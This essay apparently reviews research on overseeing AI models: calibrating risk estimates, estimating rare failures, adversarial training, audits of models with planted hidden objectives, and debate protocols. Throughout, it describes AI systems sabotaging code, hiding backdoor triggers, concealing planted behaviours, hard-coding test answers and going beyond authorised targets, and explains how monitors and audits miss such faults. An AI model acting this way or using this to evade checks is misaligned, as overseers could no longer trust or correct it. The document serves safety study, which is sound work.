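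If the overseer gives each of those 47 models a 4.3% chance of being unacceptable, it is calibrated for that group. If it clears the same models but gives each a one-in-a-million chance, its estimate is too low by a factor of more than 40,000. The 98% figure isn't enough to tell which estimate is right, because the share of bad models among those cleared also depends on how many good ones the overseer clears and how common bad ones are. If 10 of the 1,000 candidates were bad instead of 100, and the clearance rates stayed the same, the share would be about 0.4%.

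An overseer can also be calibrated and useless. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are unacceptable and the overseer gives every candidate a 10% chance of being unacceptable, it is right on average but can't tell which ones to reject.

Calibration is in one way weaker than condition 1, because it concerns groups of models rather than each model. Suppose an overseer estimates a one-in-a-million risk of failure for each of a million models, when one is certain to fail and the rest never will. Its estimates are calibrated, but it has badly underestimated the risk from one model. That might not matter to a company that picks a model at random, but training favours models with low risk estimates, which include those whose risk the overseer underestimates.

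### How likely a situation is in deployment

Hubinger's penalty multiplies the chance that an input fits a description by the chance that M fails on such an input, so P_M has to be calibrated about both. The overseer needs a model of deployment to estimate how often a situation will arise. Hubinger expects this to be hard, and he worries that M might need to learn more about how deployment differs from training, which could help M choose when to misbehave.

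He is hopeful because the overseer can stay uncertain about most situations, as long as the combined risk can still fall low enough. Suppose the company tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of failure over 10,000 inputs, or one in ten billion per input. If forged orders make up one input in 1,000, M must obey fewer than one in ten million of them. An overseer that knows less about deployment has to be more certain about M. If it knows only that forged orders make up somewhere between one input in 1,000 and one in ten, it has to establish that M obeys fewer than one in a billion of them.

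But because of the circularity between training and deployment, there may be no correct figure for the overseer to find. Suppose the company trains M to resist forged orders whenever the overseer expects them in at least one input in 2,000. Attackers send forged orders in one input in 1,000 if M is vulnerable, and give up if it is not. If the overseer predicts one in 2,000 or more, the company trains M, the attackers give up, and the true frequency is zero. If it predicts less, the company does not train M and the true frequency is one in 1,000, so the prediction is wrong in either case.

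The problem is milder if the company and the attackers respond gradually. Suppose the true frequency is one in 1,000 minus the predicted frequency. A prediction of one in 2,000 is then correct. Any continuous response has at least one correct prediction, but it may have several. For example, if a high published risk attracts attackers and a low one discourages them, either prediction could turn out to be correct.

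Imagining that the company releases M today removes the effect of further training, but attackers and users would still react to the release. Jones and colleagues similarly note, about their own forecasts, that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model and users may find new uses for it as it becomes more capable. Another option is to count everything from now on as deployment, including the rest of training. This would cover harm done during training, but the future would still depend on the prediction.

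A more promising approach, which Wu and Hilton suggest, is to test for deceptive models with a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that deployment might contain, rather than trying to predict deployment exactly. If each input is at least a thousandth as likely under the wide distribution as in deployment, the risk in deployment is at most 1,000 times the risk under the wide distribution. The company can fix this distribution in advance, so the prediction no longer has to be consistent with its own effects. But the company has to measure much smaller probabilities. To keep the risk per input below one in ten billion, it would need a risk below one in ten trillion under the wide distribution.

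For some triggers the factor is far larger than 1,000. A distribution of random digits has about a one in 10^309 chance of producing a given prime divisor of RSA-2048. Sampling cannot measure a risk that small, so the overseer would have to work it out from M's structure.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody can sample

The same difficulty affects the second estimate, which is how likely M is to fail in a situation that fits the description. The overseer can't run M on an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, but Hubinger gives two reasons why it might still be able to predict what M would do.

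A condition should make no difference to M's behaviour if M has no information about it and cannot test for it. The overseer could then ignore nearly all the conditions anyone might describe and consider only those that affect M's behaviour.

This is right about causes, but a condition that M cannot detect can still change its probability of failure. Suppose M cannot tell whether a message comes from an attacker, but fails on 10% of urgent messages and no others. If 80% of attackers' messages are urgent and only 2% of staff messages are, M fails on 8% of attackers' messages and 0.2% of staff messages, a fortyfold difference. The overseer therefore has to know which features M responds to and how often they occur together with the condition, so part of the difficulty is again in estimating what inputs M will receive in deployment.

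M can also respond to features it has no concept of. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that rewording a harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An overseer that looked only for conditions M could name would probably miss most of these differences.

Hubinger's other reason is that Amp(M), as an amplified version of M, should know every condition that M knows. Researchers have now tested whether a model can report what it knows about its own behaviour.

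### What models can predict about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with how they behaved. They used nine evaluations and tested six small to mid-sized models, plus three frontier models that each ran with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, a user disputes a model's correct answers in various subjects, and the model must predict how often it would give in for each subject. The correlation between predictions and behaviour would be 1 if they rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 if they had no linear relation.

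| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The model predicts its own behaviour from a description | 0.04 |
| The model sees the exact test questions and predicts its own behaviour | 0.24 |
| The model sees the same questions and predicts how AI agents in general behave | 0.28 |
| Other models see the questions and predict their own behaviour | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

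Models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their direct reports also understated their harmful behaviour, by 19 percentage points on average and by 42 points on one benchmark. Understatement is the dangerous direction of error for condition 1. Frontier models were not detectably better than small ones at predicting their own behaviour.

This counts against an overseer that only asks M what it would do. It is weaker evidence against Amp(M), which could combine many answers, study records and inspect M's workings. However, models had no special advantage in using their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured behaviour in other situations, the correlation was 0.19, while a separate model with the same records reached 0.28. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the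 model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

A model may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on models that make forecasts. The probes were substantially better calibrated than the models' stated forecasts. Removing an influential source from the prompt often changed the forecast without changing the written reasoning. Amp(M) may therefore need to examine M's activations to find information that M's answers leave out. The study covered forecasting questions, not a model's own future misconduct.

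There is some evidence that models have self-knowledge at a coarser level. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves differently on traits such as harmfulness and dishonesty after fine-tuning had made them misaligned. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's result, because a model might be able to tell that it has become more dishonest but not which situations would make it lie. P_M requires knowledge of those situations.

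Models do better when they predict other systems from good data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated how well AI agents performed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, using the results of other agents or tasks. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. That would be accurate enough for many decisions, but not for confirming that a risk is below one in a million, because even a 1.6-point error is 16,000 times that size.

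Capable models may also be more predictable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside observer that infers a model's beliefs from its choices in two domains, then predicts its choices in a third. Stronger models were more coherent across settings, so the observer needed less information about each new setting. But a deceptive model could also be coherent in testing, by always choosing as if it had beliefs and aims that it does not have.

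How well an overseer can predict one model's behaviour from that of other models depends on the task. Blandfort and Pawar found that largely the same academic subjects were hard for different models, and a model's results in those subjects had a correlation of 0.83 with the average of other models' results. On one test of whether agents follow a policy, the correlation was −0.09. Almost all the measurable variation in policy-following was specific to the individual model. The server company's concerns are closer to policy-following than to academic subjects, so its overseer would need information about M in particular.

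### Estimating very rare failures

If a failure is rare but possible to trigger, there are better ways to find its probability than asking for an estimate. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, set up a small version of this problem in 2024. They took language models with one to four layers and chose outputs that each appeared on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

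One approach was importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the test sample and then corrects for its increased frequency. Suppose forged orders appear in one in a million inputs. A tester creates 1,000 inputs, half of which contain a forged order, and M obeys 250 of them. Forged orders are 500,000 times as common in this sample as in reality, so the tester divides the observed failure rate of 25% by 500,000 and estimates a real failure rate of one in two million.

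The method works only if the tester can find inputs that trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from M's internal activations. They split each recorded activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, as if the two parts were independent. This turns 65,000 real activations into more than four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the real ones did.

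Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton give an example where estimation is easy even though search would be hopeless. The function SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, yet one in 2^256 is a reasonable estimate of that string's probability. So an overseer might, in principle, estimate the risk of a failure it cannot trigger.

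The comparison also made methods that found no instances of the rare event look more accurate than they were. Estimates were often zero, where Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined, so they adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that developers would not have these probabilities in deployment. They designed an error measure that is defined for estimates of zero and found that the search methods often estimated zero for the rarest events. An overseer that trusted such an estimate would approve the models that condition 1 is meant to exclude.

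Parulekar and Liu also proposed a new estimator, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For instance, if each of eight stages retains a tenth of the cases from the stage before, the final event has a probability of one in 100 million, and no single stage is hard to measure. Their method uses artificial activations instead of text. It was usually closer to the true probability than the recombination method, which tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. The recombination method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

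A company that cares most about condition 1 would choose the heavier penalty and so prefer the method that tends to overestimate. But that method can still underestimate, and one serious underestimate is enough for the company to approve a dangerous model. The results also cover only single words produced by very small models, on inputs whose words the researchers drew independently of one another.

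*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to larger models and whole answers, but for one query at a time. The method alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version and corrects for the difference between it and the original. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. The same experiments show why such estimates are needed. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it chose its most likely words, but to 74% of them at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

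However, one in 10,000 is a million times the server company's limit of one in ten billion per input. The estimate may also be too low if the unsafe version rarely fails in the way the original does. For example, steering a model towards answering harmful requests might not make it more likely to fake a backup.

The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to derive such probabilities from a network's structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this can be more efficient than sampling for simple, wide networks with random weights, including for rare events. The result may not extend to trained networks. Estimates of this kind often treat parts of a network as independent, but training can make them work together, as they would to check for the factors of RSA-2048.

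### Adjusting caution after each failure

Overman and Bayati avoid the problem of predicting deployment by adjusting their system's caution setting, λ, after every step:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − τ)

Here ℓ_t is the loss at step t (1 for a violation, 0 for a safe action), τ is the target violation rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. This conformal method uses observed errors to make corrections instead of assuming that the future will resemble the past.

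The proof requires the system to be "eventually safe", meaning that losses stop above some level of caution, λ_safe. The safe default achieves this because a sufficiently cautious agent always chooses it. But this works only if the overseers score every other action differently from the default. If they score deleting a database the same as doing nothing, no amount of caution will prevent the deletion.

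The limit on losses follows from simple bookkeeping. Caution rises by η(1 − τ) after a violation and falls by ητ after a safe action. It can never climb more than η above λ_safe, because violations stop there. So if it starts at λ_0, the number of violations in T steps is at most

τT + (λ_safe − λ_0)/η + 1

As T grows, the last two terms matter less and less, which gives the long-run limit on the violation rate.

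In one experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the patch it spent the most effort on. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch ten times, seeing only four random files from the project each time.

| Target violation rate | Vulnerable patches accepted | Issues solved |
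| --- | --- | --- |
| Always choose the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets. In another run, it stayed within about two percentage points of its target when the rate of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. But it gave up most of the agent's usefulness to do so. At the 5% target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than always choosing the low-effort patch, and still accepted 15 vulnerable patches. In a text-based adventure game, however, a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

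The limit offers very little protection against a first irreversible failure. Suppose λ_safe is 3, caution starts at 0 and η is 0.3. Even with a target of one in a million, the formula allows 11 violations in the first 10,000 steps. The company could remove the extra allowance by starting at a caution of 3.3. The formula then rules out any violation in the first million steps, but only because the agent takes the default action at every one of those steps. After that, caution keeps falling until something goes wrong, so the company learns that the agent has too much freedom only after a failure.

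Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. Even for repairable mistakes, the limit weakens when reviewers notice violations late or not at all. If reports of violations can arrive up to D steps late, the limit rises by D violations. Random reporting errors tend to cancel out over time, but consistently missed violations don't. If reviewers notice only one violation in ten, a 5% target for noticed violations allows a true violation rate of up to 50%.

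## Whether a failure in a model can be found

Accurate estimates are of little use if the overseer never considers the situation in which the model fails. Condition 2 requires that a witness exist against every model whose risk is above ε. Condition 3, which needs separate evidence, requires that Adv can find that witness without too much effort.

### Why the overseer only has to stay unsure

A witness against a bad model only has to keep the overseer unsure. This is easier because the overseer Hubinger envisages starts out very uncertain, and approves a model only once it understands the model well enough to know that it would have noticed a fault.

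Suppose Adv names the forged order, which makes up one input in 1,000, and the overseer cannot follow how M decides whose orders to obey. The overseer gives M a 1% chance of obeying this one. The estimated risk is then one in 100,000 per input, which is 100,000 times the server company's limit of one in ten billion. That is enough to stop the release, although the overseer has no evidence that M would obey.

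Condition 2 fails when an overseer finds no fault and becomes too confident that there is none. Suppose the overseer initially estimates a 1% chance that M has a fault that will show up in deployment, and its inspection catches half of all such faults. Finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 0.5%, which is still 5,000 times the company's limit of one in a million for the whole deployment. To reach that limit, the inspection could miss no more than about one such fault in 10,000.

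Being hard to understand therefore doesn't help M get approved. The overseer wrongly approves M only if it overestimates how well it has inspected M, perhaps because an innocent explanation of M's workings looks complete. So Hubinger thinks condition 2 depends heavily on how well the overseer's tools work against a model that is trying to fool them. The overseer is equally strict with good models, which makes condition 4 harder to meet.

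### Dividing the work between Adv and the overseer

Christiano thought the most fundamental obstacle was building a good adversary. Hubinger's version moves much of the difficulty to P_M, but as he says, the work still has to be done. How much of it falls to the adversary and how much to P_M depends on how detailed α is.

| Description | What Adv has to do | What the overseer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
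| M receives an order it should refuse | Almost nothing | Foresee every such order and M's response to it |
| An urgent message, apparently from the head of operations, orders M to skip a backup and record it as done | Suspect that urgency and rank affect M | Work out how M treats urgent orders from superiors |
| The full text of one such message, with its date and job number | Find wording that works | Run M and look at the result |

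The most detailed description makes estimation easy, but it can cover too few inputs to matter. Suppose one forged order in ten billion has exactly that text. It then makes up one input in ten trillion, so even if M is certain to obey it, the product of the two probabilities is a thousand times below the company's limit. The overseer has to treat the message as an example of a wider kind and judge how wide that kind is, which makes the estimation harder again.

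Anthropic's "abstractive red-teaming", from March 2026, works at the middle level. It searches for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that reliably make a model act against its intended character. Developers can then write queries that fit a category and run the model on them. The method helps less when a failure depends on something like the factors of RSA-2048, because developers don't know the factors and so can't write the query.

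How Adv should search also depends on how much of M the overseer understands. If M is opaque, Hubinger suggests that Adv name any failure that the parts the overseer understands do not rule out. If M is transparent, Adv should be able to read the failure directly from M's workings. Both searches take fairly little effort. The search takes a lot of effort when the overseer believes it understands M but has missed something in it.

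### How quickly the search gets harder

In Christiano's illustration, the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so a day of searching would reach about the 16th failure and a hundred days only about the 23rd.

Whether this is good enough depends on how often the remaining failures occur. Suppose, to extend the illustration, that the Nth failure arises once in 2^N inputs, and that developers repair each one they find. The remaining risk per input is about one in 65,000 after a day and one in eight million after a hundred days. To get it below one in ten billion, they would have to find and repair the 34th failure, which would take more than 500 years.

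Now suppose better descriptions make each failure only 1.2 times as hard to find as the one before, so that the Nth takes 1.2^N seconds. Adv would then find the 34th in about eight minutes. Slowing the growth in difficulty helps far more than adding time or computers. Nobody has measured the real growth rate for a large model.

A commenter on Christiano's post raised a different doubt. He found it plausible that an adversary with enough information could find every way a model might fail. But a justified guarantee also requires knowing that the adversary has found them all, which he thought would be very hard.

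### Proposing a situation and recognising one

A reader of Hubinger's post argued that the scheme gives the adversary, Adv, the harder task, because proposing a solution in mathematics and computing is usually harder than checking one. Adv has to propose situations in which M would fail, while M only has to recognise such a situation when it arrives, and may not have predicted that it would fail there.

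The reader also gave a partial answer after discussing the point with Hubinger. If M already plans to misbehave in some situation, something has already proposed that situation, and M must contain some record of it. With enough transparency, Adv can look for the record instead of inventing the situation. An example quoted on AXRP is a model that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. Finding such an input by trial would take about 10^24 attempts, but someone who found the check in the model's weights could describe it in one sentence.

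The answer does not cover models without such a record. Hubinger pointed to suboptimality alignment, in which a model behaves acceptably because its reasoning is flawed. For example, the server model might leave the backups alone only because it hasn't worked out that deleting them would save money. To find this failure, Adv has to think of a document listing backup costs before M sees one, and the overseer has to predict what M would conclude from it.

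Amplification should help here, because the copies in Amp(M) can work on a question that has not yet come up for M. If the person asks one copy how to cut storage costs as far as possible, it may immediately suggest deleting the backups. But this advantage shrinks if the copies have only an afternoon and M then runs for months after release, because M may eventually have had more time to reason than all of Amp(M).

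Suboptimality alignment probably doesn't include every failure that M has not already planned. The maze agent that pursues red things fails when it enters a maze with a blue door, even though its reasoning has no gap and nothing in it refers to such mazes. Adv could still work out when the agent would fail, but since there is no trigger to find, it would have to understand the agent's objective and identify when pursuing it would differ from reaching the door.

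In the AXRP interview, the host suggested that a model could steer events towards circumstances nobody had tested, and fail only then. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable, so the overseer should catch it at that stage. This gives the overseer an earlier and perhaps easier failure to look for, but only in models that steer on purpose.

### Finding failures one at a time

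*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured how hard it was to find failures that people could easily recognise. The team, at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had one language model continue short pieces of fan fiction by a sentence. A second model, the classifier, was meant to block any continuation in which a character was injured. A failure was a continuation with an injury that the classifier let through.

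Contractors first wrote such failures by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased them to produce more. In a third round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The team retrained the classifier after each round. These are the average times a contractor needed to find one failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
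| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training on nearly 19,000 examples from these attacks roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. In Christiano's illustration, the time doubles in the same way from one failure to the next. Anyone with the tool could still expect to find a failure in under half an hour. Training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes.

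The failures that contractors found in the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of them had apparently existed before retraining without anyone finding them. The contractors' later discoveries also seemed milder. One hinted that a character's father had died, while in an earlier one a character lost a hand. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with different tactics, they found more serious failures involving direct injury. When a search finds only mild failures, the reason may therefore be the limits of the searchers as much as the reliability of the model.

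### Audits of models with planted faults

Redwood's contractors knew what kind of failure to look for, but people who audit a finished model often don't. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (March 2025), describes an exercise in which auditors had to discover what was wrong as well as where. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed *reward models* would score highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models score answers during training in place of people. The model learned from invented documents about 52 supposed errors in these scores, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate.

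Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and one could only send it messages.

| Team | Access | Result | Total hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights and data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no tools that interpret the model's internal activity | Found the objective | 10 |
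| 4 | Messages only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

Team 4's result shows the difference between conditions 2 and 3. The invented documents mention an Oxford study of reward models, and the model would describe all 52 errors to anyone who asked about that study. So a witness existed, and Team 4 had the access it needed to find it. But the team never thought to ask about the study, which Marks and colleagues attribute to the very large number of explanations it had to consider.

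Team 4 had, however, found enough to meet Hubinger's weaker standard. It had noticed several odd behaviours, and the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. An overseer with that information would have no grounds for confidence that the model was acceptable, and could refuse to approve it without learning what was wrong with it.

The other teams had an advantage that real auditors may lack. The invented documents stated the key facts outright, so a search for the right words would find them, even though they made up only one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents the teams received. If a fault develops gradually from many sources, there might be no such documents to find.

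Automated auditors did worse on the same exercise. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025), an AI agent identified the objective in 13% of runs. Pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in other models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

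The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

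In one of the planted behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The pseudo-input "the user works at Anthropic" is a good witness because anyone can check it in minutes once they have thought of it.

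This supports the argument that proposing is the harder part. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. In one case, a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

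Extra evidence could make the search worse. Some agents received summaries of conversations generated by the auditing tool Petri. They recognised a model that gives in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they recognised a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60. They relied on the summaries and explored less, and their overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Two searches, one with the summaries and one without, would probably find more than either alone.

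If the server company's overseer puts the chance of a fault at 1% and uses an audit that catches 58% of faults, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 0.4%. Repeating the audit would help less than the 58% suggests, because the audit's failures are concentrated in certain models and behaviours. But AuditBench requires the agent to name the behaviour, while condition 2 requires only reasonable doubt, so audits might succeed much more often by that weaker standard.

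### When the search finds a fault but the overseer misses it

A witness is useful only if it reaches whoever decides. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's own audit on five models. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. The other two were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who helps run Anthropic's real audits had two hours to classify the models.

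The researcher classified all five correctly. The automated audit alone exposed only one saboteur. It had also produced clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and it almost always flagged them in its notes on individual conversations. But it lost these examples when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated audit would have succeeded if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

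The researcher estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur would try to sabotage the company. His estimate for each benign model was below 50%, and he found some warning signs that he would have followed up in a real audit. These estimates were enough to tell the two groups apart, but an overseer that required the chance of sabotage to be as low as one in a million would have rejected all five models.

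### Faults that nobody planted

Accidents can also provide the description that Adv would otherwise have to find. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then used the incident to build a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Even zero failures in a thousand cases would be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, and the test covers only situations like the original incident.

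OpenAI has also moved some of its searching earlier, introducing an alignment evaluation for Astra that could block a model before OpenAI's own staff used it. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Astra had avoided a similar failure in every case of the earlier test, so a good result for one version did not reliably predict how the next would behave.

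In this case, the search found a real fault in time for the company to act on it. But one case is little evidence of how often such searches succeed. When researchers plant faults in a model, they can count how many the auditors missed. Nobody has that figure for GPT-6.1 Astra, or for the models that passed their tests and went on sale.

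## Whether a flaw in a debate can be found

Audits of models with planted faults show how often a search succeeds, but not that it would succeed against every model. For debate, researchers have proved more general theorems. Like Adv, the opponent in a debate looks for a flaw in the other side's argument and shows it to the judge. The theorems specify when an honest opponent can do this with a realistic amount of computation.

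Here, Alice defends a claim and Bob opposes it. The rules of their debate, called the protocol, are *complete* if Alice can win when her claim is true, and *sound* if Bob can defeat a false claim. An unsound protocol might approve a dangerous model, while an incomplete one might reject a good model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate define what is correct by human judgements, so they do not cover a judge who is mistaken.

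### Debaters with unlimited power

The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues that proposed debate also proved the first theorem about it. The theorem assumes that the judge can do any calculation whose number of steps grows polynomially with the length of the question, n, such as n² or n³. The questions this judge can answer alone form a class called P. If one debater can offer a proof for the judge to check, the judge can answer the questions in NP. If two debaters take turns for a polynomial number of rounds and both play perfectly, the judge can answer the questions in PSPACE, which are those a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is how to play Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

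The method is the same repeated halving as in the debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that the server company's records are intact after a billion operations. She states exactly what the servers held halfway through, Bob disputes one of the halves, and they keep halving the disputed part until they reach a single operation, which the judge can check.

If Alice's claim is false, at least one of the two halves contains an error in every round, so Bob wins if he always chooses a half that contains one. But to choose, he needs to know what the servers really held at the midpoint, and he may have to repeat half a billion operations to find out. For some PSPACE questions, the number of operations grows exponentially with n. The theorem still holds in these cases because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

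### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Beth Barnes and her colleagues tested debate with human debaters and judges. In a 2020 post, Barnes reported that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The team had no remedy for these *obfuscated arguments* and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A fast test shows that it is not, but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one claim is false but not which one. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose in two, and so on. It takes about 1,024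 rounds to reach a single number, so Bob's chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in 10^308.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She can produce the false argument cheaply because she never has to find its flaw.

Here Bob could present the fast test as his own argument, but he may not have such an alternative for other false claims. The judge also cannot rule for Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about every true argument. Under that rule, the protocol would be sound but incomplete. The problem with obfuscated arguments is therefore finding the flaw, because no feasible search can reach it, even though the judge would recognise it at once.

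### Writing out the whole argument

One solution, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to give up recursion. Alice must write out her whole argument in steps, each small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it and identifies one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a flaw behind a difficult sub-claim, because Bob can go through the steps in order and each one is easy to check.

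The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the argument has T steps, the debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. For a legal contract, for example, people would have to judge only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

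A second theorem allows for disagreement between people. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice reviews the published studies and excludes one because she thinks three in four people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this estimate, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. Under these rules, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and a majority vote over about 130 debates raises that to 99%.

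This theorem applies only if small changes in human judgement have a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability of a "yes" to each question changes by at most x, the probability that the conclusion is "yes" must change by less than K times x, for some number K. The number of human judgements required grows with K². Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires millions of judgements to settle one disputed step, although the constants differ in the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked with proof software.

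K can also be very large. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is sound only if every clause is. If the probability that a judge approves each clause falls from 100% to 99.99%, the probability that the judge approves all of them falls to 37%. K is then more than 6,000, so the protocol saves nothing.

Because everything must be written out, a debater defending a large program has to explain why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Some computations may have no argument that is short enough to write out and that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a debate could handle these cases and still give the honest debater an efficient strategy.

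The judge's time is a smaller obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits the judge has to read. If Alice records the result of every step in a computation and Bob names the wrong step, the judge needs only the location Bob gives and three bits of Alice's record. For a circuit with a billion logic gates, that is 33 bits. In general, for any question that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But the theorem again assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that a real Bob could find the wrong step.

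### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, keeps the recursion but gives Bob an easier job. He only gives each sub-claim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that M's new backup program is safe, and Bob gives this a probability of 0.6. A round then goes as follows:

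1. Alice says whether 0.6 is too high, too low or about right. Here she says it is too low.
2. She offers nine sub-claims, each stating that the program passes a particular test. Under a rule agreed in advance, the program counts as safe if most of the nine are true.
3. Bob gives each sub-claim a probability.
4. A trusted source of random numbers marks each sub-claim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns the results into 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe.
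5. Alice receives this result minus 0.6, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had said "too high", the signs would be reversed.
6. Alice chooses one of the nine sub-claims, and the next round is about Bob's probability for that one.

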